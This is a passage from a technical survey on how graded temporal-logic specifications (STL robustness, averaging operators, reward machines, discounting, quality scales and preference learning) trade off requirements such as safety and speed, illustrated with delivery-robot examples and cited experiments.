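This "and" is monotone and idempotent but fails the unit condition, since it turns 0.2 and 1 into 0.55 rather than 0.2. It gives Robot A about 0.67 and Robot B 0.65, so it ranks A above B, as the average does. But a violated requirement always makes the score negative, however good the other grade is. A good grade can still offset a bad one when comparing two robots that both fail. Grades of −0.5 and 0.9 give −0.25, which beats the −0.3 of a robot with −0.3 on both.

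AGM also averages over time, which changes the meaning of "eventually". If three signals exceed a limit by 0.5 at four, two and one of four time points respectively, each has an ordinary robustness of 0.5 for "eventually above the limit", but their AGM values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret their operator to mean that the condition should be satisfied as early and for as long as possible. A robot that maximises AGM would therefore linger in the mail room even if its manager wanted only one brief visit.

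In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to visit two regions, each within its own time limit. They computed one controller that maximised a smooth approximation of ordinary robustness and another that maximised AGM. Across 100 simulations with various levels of random noise added to the controls, the first controller failed 58% of the time and the AGM controller 41%. The AGM controller stayed in each region for two or three time steps instead of one, which probably explains most of the difference. If so, the result supports averaging over time more than averaging over requirements.

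Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, look for an "and" that helps a learning algorithm. If several requirements have the same grade, improving any one of them should raise the combined score, but it doesn't when the score is the minimum of the grades. They also want idempotence, the correct sign, smoothness wherever a single requirement is worst, a result between the lowest and highest grades, and independence from the scale of the grades.

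Together these conditions rule out monotonicity, for much the same reason as in the short proof above. Robustness has no upper limit, so infinity takes the place of 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that their conditions imply the unit law in the limit, meaning that the score must return to the lowest grade as all the other grades grow. So a score that rises when another grade improves must fall again as the other grades keep growing.

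For positive grades, their own "and" is a weighted average in which grade ρᵢ has the weight

exp(−ν(ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min),

where ρ_min is the lowest grade and ν controls how close the result is to the minimum. With ν = 3, the value they use in their experiments, a robot with safety 0.4 and speed 0.6 scores 0.436. If its speed improves to 1.0, the score falls to 0.407. No manager would want a faster, equally safe robot to rank lower. As a training signal the rule makes more sense, because it encourages the learner to raise all the grades together.

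They tested three scores on a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby regions repeatedly, at least once every four seconds. Only one of the two obvious solutions was physically possible. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution, with different amounts of guidance for the robot's exploration:

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
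| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New score | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new score reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the minimum, but without guidance it more often led to the infeasible solution. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect AGM did badly because it is discontinuous. When one grade is 1 and the other rises just above 0, the AGM score jumps from 0 to 0.41.

### An average inside a reward machine

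*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates an STL formula into an automaton with clocks and bases the reward on its states, rather than on robustness, which depends on the history of the run. At an "and", the automaton splits into copies that all have to accept, and they divide their parent's share equally. The reward at each step is proportional to the total share in accepting states, so it averages over the requirements joined by "and".

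A strategy with the maximum return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. When the return is below 1, meeting one requirement can make up for failing another. Suppose one strategy always meets the first of two requirements and never the second, while another strategy meets both on half of its runs and neither on the rest. Both have a return of about 0.5, but the first strategy satisfies the whole formula with probability 0 and the second strategy with probability 0.5.

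In their experiments, a controller had to move a signal above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit to a target. In five simulated environments, they compared their method with learners that received robustness as a reward and could see past observations. On the harder task, the reward machines led to optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates, while the other learners did much worse than on the easier one. The methods differed in both memory and reward, so the results don't show whether averaging the copies helped. Leaving the safe interval also ended the episode, so the safety requirement counted for more than it would have in the average alone.

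The same task shows the advantage of using the minimum. Suppose the signal turns round at distance p from the centre on both sides. The margin for reaching the targets is p − 3, and the safety margin is 6 − p. Their minimum is highest at p = 4.5, halfway between the edge of the target and the edge of the safe interval. Their average is 1.5 for every p, including p = 7, which is outside the safe interval.

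### Good runs that pay for bad ones

Even when the minimum is used on each trajectory, good trajectories can still compensate for bad ones, because a learner usually maximises an expected value. A robot that scores 0.9 on every run has the same expected value as one that scores 1 on nine runs out of ten and causes a disaster, scoring 0, on the tenth.

For values between 0 and 1, the expected value limits how often bad runs can occur. If the expected value is e, the probability of a value of v or less is at most (1 − e)/(1 − v). With an expected value of 0.9, at most 20% of runs can have a value of 0.5 or less. STL robustness often has no fixed upper limit, so a few excellent runs can outweigh any number of violations. A strategy with robustness 80 on one run in ten and −1 on the others has an expected robustness of 7.1. By expected robustness, this strategy ranks above one that scores 5 every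 time, although it violates the formula on 90% of its runs.

Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction instead of expected robustness. They also report average robustness, but they count negative scores as 0, so the averages don't reflect how severe the violations were. Their satisfaction rates do show how often violations occurred.

Real evaluations can have very uneven scores. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) plots the robustness of every trajectory from six learned policies, and the scores form two clusters, one around 80 and one around 0. If a policy had half of its runs in each cluster, its average would be about 40, which is far from the score of any of its runs.

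It also matters whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over runs. Suppose a robot stands still on half of its runs, with safety 1 and speed 0, and moves fast and dangerously on the rest, with safety 0 and speed 1. Both expected grades are 0.5, so their minimum is 0.5. If the minimum is taken on each run first, every run scores 0, and so the average is 0.

### How people combine graded criteria

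If the three conditions described how people use "and", their combined judgements would follow the minimum. In 1980, Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno tested this by asking people to grade items on two criteria separately and then on both together. In one of their two data sets, the combined judgement was how close a tile came to an ideal tile. They proposed the rule

(xy)^γ · (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y))^{1−γ},

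which mixes a fuzzy "and" (γ = 1) with a fuzzy "or" (γ = 0).

Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004), in *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*, fitted this rule and three others to both data sets. The best values of γ for Zimmermann and Zysno's rule were 0.41 and 0.54, about halfway between "and" and "or". The last column of the table shows the fitted rules applied to the two delivery robots. The weights from either data set give the same result.

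| Rule | Variance explained, first data set | Variance explained, second data set | Preferred robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and Zysno | 92.5% | 91.7% | A |
| Weighted average of minimum and maximum | 94.2% | 92.4% | B |
| Power of the product, (xy)^γ | 87.2% | 93.9% | B |
| Weighted average of Łukasiewicz "and" and "or" | 93.1% | 67.6% | A |

The first two rules fit the data almost equally well, which suggests that people let a good grade partly make up for a bad one. But the two rules rank the robots differently, so the data don't show how much compensation people would accept in a close case.

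Gediga and colleagues also object that Zimmermann and Zysno fitted average ratings. A rule that fits the averages may not describe any individual. Suppose two people both combine grades as two thirds of the minimum plus one third of the maximum. One grades an item 0.9 and 0.1 on two criteria, and the other grades it 0.1 and 0.9. Each gives a combined grade of 0.367, so the average combined grade is also 0.367. But their average grades on the two criteria are 0.5 and 0.5, for which the same rule predicts 0.5, so the rule fails on the averages even though it describes both people exactly.

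In their own experiment, 60 students rated the resemblance of coloured ellipses to a green circle, and another 25 did the same for a red one. None of the traditional t-norms fitted the ratings. For the green group's average ratings, Zimmermann and Zysno's rule and the power of the product each explained 97% of the variance. For individual ratings, the mix of minimum and maximum fitted best, with an average weight of about 0.8 on the minimum, but it explained only 52% of the variance.

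Other studies produced different results. Gediga and colleagues cite one that supports the product, one that supports the minimum and two that strongly support averaging. In a study of colour, people sometimes gave a shade a higher grade for orange than for either red or yellow, which no t-norm allows if "orange" means "red and yellow". Douven reports that the minimum and the product both did rather poorly in a 1979 experiment by Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno.

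Most of these experiments concern how well an object fits a description. Someone who calls a slightly flattened green disc "mostly a green circle" may still refuse to accept a higher risk of collision in exchange for faster mail delivery.

### What it costs to prevent compensation

A *veto threshold* sets the score to 0 whenever a requirement's grade falls below a minimum. If the threshold for safety is 0.5 and the score is otherwise the average of safety and speed, Robot A gets 0 and Robot B gets 0.65. But a robot with safety 0.5 and speed 1.0 gets 0.75 and beats Robot B. An optimiser can therefore still raise the score by trading safety for speed until safety just meets the threshold, where a tiny measurement error can change the score from 0.75 to 0.

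In reinforcement learning, ending the episode can serve as a veto. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, run several reward machines in parallel and add up their weighted rewards, so a high reward for one requirement can make up for a low reward for another. Their machines can also end an episode when an STL condition is met, such as the agent being stuck. If a violation ends the episode, the agent loses all later rewards, which deters violations only if those rewards would have been positive. If the agent is penalised at every step, it may do better by committing a violation to end the episode early.

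A *lexicographic order* compares safety first and uses speed only to break ties. With continuous grades, exact ties almost never occur, so speed rarely affects the ranking. A robot with safety 0.7001 beats one with safety 0.7, however slow the safer robot is. No real-valued score can represent this order on all pairs of grades from 0 to 1. Each safety grade would need its own interval of scores to cover the different speeds. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number, but there are more safety grades than rational numbers.

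Rounding the grades solves both problems. If safety and speed take only the values 0, 0.1, …, 1, the score (11 × safety + speed)/12 ranks robots lexicographically, because one step of safety changes the score more than the whole range of speed. But the expected score need not preserve this order. Suppose a strategy loses one step of safety on every tenth run and raises speed from 0 to 1 on every run. Its expected score falls by 0.009 for safety and rises by 0.083 for speed, so a learner that maximises the expected score will choose it.

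A *hard constraint* takes safety out of the score, as in the games that combine a Boolean requirement with an average. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) describe the drawbacks of two common versions in reinforcement learning. A limit on total cost requires a number for each kind of harm, which is hard to assign. A ban on unsafe states is simpler, but it can make a robot overcautious and may miss requirements that concern a whole trajectory. They instead use LTL formulas, which can express such requirements.

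An absolute constraint also doesn't help choose between strategies when every strategy might violate it. If a visitor can always step in front of the robot, no strategy guarantees that the robot and visitor never touch, and the constraint alone gives no reason to prefer a robot that brakes to one that doesn't.

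## Where the numbers come from: discount rates, quality scales and thresholds

When every strategy might violate a constraint, the manager has to weigh violations against other goals, and most graded languages require numbers for that. A request such as "answer promptly and handle parcels gently" doesn't include a discount factor, a scale for gentleness or a threshold. The user has to add them, and a small difference in any of them can change which strategy is best.

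### Discount rates

Suppose the delivery robot can deliver a parcel by two routes. The long way always takes ten steps. The short cut takes two but works only with probability 0.6, and otherwise the robot gets stuck for good. With discount factor γ, "eventually delivered" has expected value γ¹⁰ for the long way and 0.6γ² for the short cut. The two are equal when γ⁸ = 0.6, or γ ≈ 0.938.

| γ | Long way | Short cut |
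|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.938 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Factors of 0.90 and 0.95 both look reasonable, but they lead to opposite choices. Few managers could say which of them they mean.

The factor applies to each step, so its effect also depends on how long a step is. If an engineer splits every step in two for finer control and leaves the factor at 0.95, the routes take 20 and 4 steps. Their values become 0.36 and 0.49, so the short cut now scores higher. To preserve the original preferences, the engineer has to change the factor to √0.95, or about 0.975.

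The shape of the discount function matters too. With 1/(i + 1) for a delay of i steps, the short cut scores 0.2 and the long way 0.09. If both routes start ten steps from now, the long way scores higher, at 0.048 against 0.046. A robot that plans ahead would choose the long way, but would switch to the short cut if it re-evaluated the formula at the junction. Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, because a shared delay multiplies both values by the same number. For discounted LTL, Almagor and colleagues also describe a variant in which the value of late events tends towards a number other than 0, such as 1/2 for someone ambivalent about the future.

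A user who wants a patient robot can avoid choosing a rate by asking for a strategy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. This criterion is called *Blackwell optimality*. Such a strategy exists in every finite MDP with discounted rewards, and *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) credits David Blackwell with the proof. How close the factor must be depends on the model. If the long way took 100 steps, the preference would flip at about 0.995. The criterion also allows very long delays, since a certain delivery after a million steps would still beat the short cut.

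### Quality scales

Suppose each delivery gets a grade for how gently the robot handled the parcel. One strategy always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.2 or 0.9 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected grade, 0.55. Gentleness could also have been defined as the square root of these grades. That scale ranks any two deliveries in the same order, but the first strategy now has the higher expected grade, 0.707 against 0.698.

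On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the grades matters, so any strictly increasing rescaling is equally valid. On a *cardinal* scale, differences also matter, and the only valid rescalings have the form ax + b with a > 0, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the rules for combining ordinal grades, which include the median but not the arithmetic mean. A continuous rule that commutes with every increasing rescaling of the real line can use only minimum and maximum. If it also treats all the grades alike, it must return the grade at a fixed position in the order, such as the lowest or second lowest.

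LTL's temporal operators take minima and maxima over time, so many graded formulas pass this test. Other constructions allow fewer rescalings:

| Construction | Rescalings of the basic grades that never change a ranking |
|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum, F, G and U | Any increasing one, applied to all grades alike |
| Lexicographic order | Any increasing ones, even a different one for each requirement |
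| Formulas that also use 1 − x | Increasing ones that turn 1 − x into 1 minus the new x |
| Product of positive grades | cxᵏ, with c and k positive |
| Weighted minimum; discounted "eventually" | Multiplication by a positive constant |
| Weighted average, limit average, expected value | ax + b, with a positive |
| Sum of rewards over episodes of different lengths | Multiplication by a positive constant |

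Rescaling the grades can change how a formula with negation ranks trajectories, even when the rescaling preserves the order of the grades. The formula p ∨ ¬q has the value 0.5 on a trajectory where (p, q) has the grades (0.5, 0.9), and 0.4 on one where the grades are (0.3, 0.6). Squaring all the grades changes these values to 0.25 and 0.64, so the second trajectory now ranks higher.

The condition that all grades change alike also matters, particularly in signal temporal logic, where margins have physical units. Suppose one robot has margins of 1 metre and 5 percentage points of battery, and another has margins of 2 metres and 1.5 percentage points. If each robot's grade is the smaller of its two margins, the second robot scores higher, by 1.5 to 1. If position is measured in centimetres instead, the position margins become 100 and 200, and the first robot scores higher, by 5 to 1.5.

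Expected values need cardinal grades, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get them from a person's choices between gambles. If those choices meet a few consistency conditions, outcomes can be given numbers such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. This assignment of numbers, called a utility function, is unique up to rescalings of the form ax + b with a > 0. To measure it, one can set the roughest delivery at 0 and the gentlest at 1. For a delivery in between, the manager then compares it with a gamble that gives either the gentlest or the roughest delivery, and says what probability of the gentlest would make the two equally good. If the answer is 71%, the delivery has a utility of 0.71, even if a sensor-based formula grades it 0.5.

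Two common objectives avoid the problem. A plain LTL formula has only two values, so maximising its expected value means maximising the probability of satisfaction, and no increasing rescaling changes how strategies rank. Ranking strategies by their worst-case value is also unaffected by such rescaling. It favours the strategy that always scores 0.5 on both engineers' scales.

### Thresholds

A user can also ask for the strategy with the highest probability of reaching a threshold t. Suppose the robot has three strategies:

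| Threshold t | Always scores 0.6 | Always scores 0.8 | Scores 0.95 or 0.1, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.81 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising t from 0.80 to 0.81 replaces a reliable strategy with one that does very badly half the time, and the expected grade falls from 0.8 to 0.525. At t = 0.60, the first two strategies tie, so an algorithm may return the worse one. Discounted formulas have the same problem, because a threshold on them acts as a deadline. If the deadline is three steps, a controller may take all three every time, even when it could answer at once.

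Both faults disappear in this example if we look for the highest threshold that some strategy reaches with certainty, which is 0.8. Threshold probabilities also stay the same under any increasing rescaling, provided the user rescales the threshold too.

### Testing the numbers

Someone who cannot justify a number can still check whether it changes the decision. For the two routes, an engineer can report that the long one is best for every discount factor γ above 0.938. If the manager considers values from 0.97 to 0.99 plausible, the exact value does not change the best route.

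Thresholds can similarly show whether a choice between strategies depends on the quality scale. For grades between 0 and 1, the expected grade is the area under the curve that plots, for each threshold t, the probability that the grade is at least t. One strategy does at least as well as another under every increasing rescaling exactly when its curve is never below the other's. The curves for the sure 0.5 and the gamble between 0.2 and 0.9 cross, so the choice depends on the scale. If the gamble were between 0.5 and 0.9, it would be the better choice on any increasing scale.

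Such tests get harder when a specification has dozens of weights, because the engineer has to vary them together. And if the best strategy changes within the plausible range, the manager still has to choose a number.

### Grades without numbers

Robust LTL and robust CTL derive their grades from the formula alone. As Nayak and colleagues point out, the designer therefore does not have to decide how many violations to permit or how heavily to penalise each one. The rules for combining the five truth values use only minimum, maximum and comparisons, so the result does not depend on any numerical scale.

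The difficulty returns when chance is involved, because the five values do not determine whether a guaranteed 0011 is better than an even chance of 0111 or 0001. One can maximise the probability of reaching at least 0111, but that requires choosing a threshold. A manager who disagrees with the built-in order also has no parameter to adjust.

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) uses only the order of rewards during learning. Its example of a bad tradeoff is letting several cured patients make up for one death. The method estimates how often each action leads to each reward level. It then scores an action by its probability of getting a better reward than another available action, averaged over the alternatives, with ties counting half. On several standard test problems, this did about as well as learning from numerical rewards, with early signs of an advantage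 when the rewards were simple and less carefully engineered.

Rescaling doesn't affect this score, but adding another action can change how two existing actions rank. The sure 0.5 and the gamble between 0.2 and 0.9 tie, since each beats the other half the time. Adding a third action that always gives 0.6 puts the gamble ahead, by 0.5 to 0.25. If the third action always gives 0.3 instead, the sure option leads by 0.75 to 0.5. The score also counts how often an action wins but ignores by how much. A treatment that cures 99% of patients and kills 1% has a 0.99 probability of beating one that changes nothing, so rare deaths still count for little unless the designer separately forbids the lowest level.

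### Learning from comparisons

People may find it easier to compare two behaviours than to choose numbers. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, use comparisons to learn an automaton with an output at each state, which they can convert into a reward machine. Their algorithm, REMAP, extends L\*, Dana Angluin's classic method for learning automata by asking questions:

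1. The learner builds a table with beginnings of sequences as rows and endings as columns. Each entry is an unknown that stands for the output after the combined sequence.
2. A teacher says which of two sequences is better, or that they are equal. The learner merges unknowns that must be equal and records the other answers as inequalities.
3. Beginnings with identical rows become one state. The learner adds sequences until every transition is determined.
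4. A constraint solver picks outputs that satisfy all the inequalities.
5. The teacher either accepts the automaton or returns a sequence on which it is wrong, together with the correct output. The learner adds this information and continues.

REMAP always finds the smallest correct automaton if the teacher can check proposals exactly. If that automaton has n states and k possible outputs, REMAP makes at most n + k − 1 proposals. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 reward-machine tasks with a simulated, perfectly consistent teacher. The exact version always succeeded. When the teacher checked proposals only on random samples, the success rate approached 100% as the samples grew. For N distinct sequences, the exact version needed about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, or roughly 1,460 for N = 1,000.

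However, the comparisons do not determine the numbers. If "delivered" is better than "nothing happened", which is better than "hit a visitor", the rewards 1, 0, −1 and 1, 0, −100 fit equally well. The learner knows the possible outputs in advance and gets their true values from the corrections in step 5. The teacher also compares only the final output of each sequence, which for a reward machine is the latest reward. A person would probably judge the whole trajectory.

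Step 5 is also difficult for people. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) point out that non-experts may be unable to judge a proposed specification or construct a counterexample. Their learner finds a trajectory that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, and asks only whether that trajectory is acceptable. When it compared every rival formula, it identified all 36 targets, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. The teacher was again simulated, and the formulas are ordinary LTLf, without grades.

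Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn an automaton whose states have ranks instead of numbers, and some ranks may be incomparable. In their example, the supervisor of a flower-pollinating robot most wants tulips first and then another kind, but does not rank "only tulips" against "two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids". Deciding whether any automaton of a given size fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, but their algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds the right automaton if the sample is informative enough. With 200 random sequences, each compared with half of the others, it succeeded in nine trials out of ten. That takes about 10,000 comparisons or more, which is too many for a supervisor to make, though a program could generate them.

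Learning only the weights of a fixed formula takes far fewer examples than learning the whole specification. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) attaches positive weights to the operators of signal temporal logic, so that an "and" can have the value min(w₁x, w₂y), where x and y are the values of its two parts. Positive weights never change the sign of the result, so a trajectory that violates the formula cannot outrank one that satisfies it.

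Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learned such weights from eight people. Each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives past a stop sign and 50 past a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the traffic rules. The weighted formulas predicted held-out choices about as well as two standard methods:

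| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The larger difference was in safety. In a test with one participant's data, the two standard methods ranked a lawful drive above an unlawful one in 40% and 31% of pairs, because their training data contained no violations. The weighted formula did so in every pair, as its construction guarantees. A practical limit was that comparing even 50 pairs could overwhelm a participant.

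*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that searches for the best weights by taking logarithms, which turn products of weights and margins into sums and leave minima and maxima in place. In a robot experiment, reversing one of only five preference answers changed the robot's path. The method was also used to rank Formula 1 drivers at Monza, learning from three earlier races. When the data included cars that failed to start or finish and the formula left out lap times, the learned weights ordered 90.2% of training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of pairs in the 2025 race. Randomly sampled weights averaged 78.9% on that race. With lap times in the formula, the learned weights ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in both the training data and the 2025 race.

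People do not compare gambles in any of these five learning studies. Their answers can rank trajectories but don't solve the square-root problem. The Bradley–Terry model produces cardinal numbers by assuming that people choose more consistently when the difference in value is larger. A difference of 1 means that they choose the better option about 73% of the time. But under this model, someone who always prefers a delivery one second faster would appear to value that second infinitely.

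In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton ranks trajectories, and a learner fits a numerical reward to those rankings. This removes the need for human comparisons, but the sizes of the rewards depend on the fitting method.

### Numbers in hand-written rewards

Defenders of graded languages can reply that ordinary rewards need all these numbers too. Zap and colleagues observe that learned behaviour is sensitive to reward values and that setting them by hand can bias the result. The reward in the first section gave +1 for a punctual answer, −1 for a late one and −20 for a flat battery, so a flat battery lowered the total as much as giving ten answers late instead of on time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a flat battery 22 steps from now lowers the total only about as much as giving one answer late now. This trade-off depends on the discount factor, which is not part of the reward function and is often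 just a setting of the learning algorithm.

In *service* ⊕_{2/3} *charge*, by contrast, anyone can see that one point of *charge* makes up for half a point of *service*, and the manager can object. The advantage is limited, though. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues note that end users find weights hard to interpret. The formula also doesn't show the scales behind *service* and *charge*. The deadline formula in plain LTL contains a number too, but the manager can check "within three steps" against what the people waiting for parcels need.
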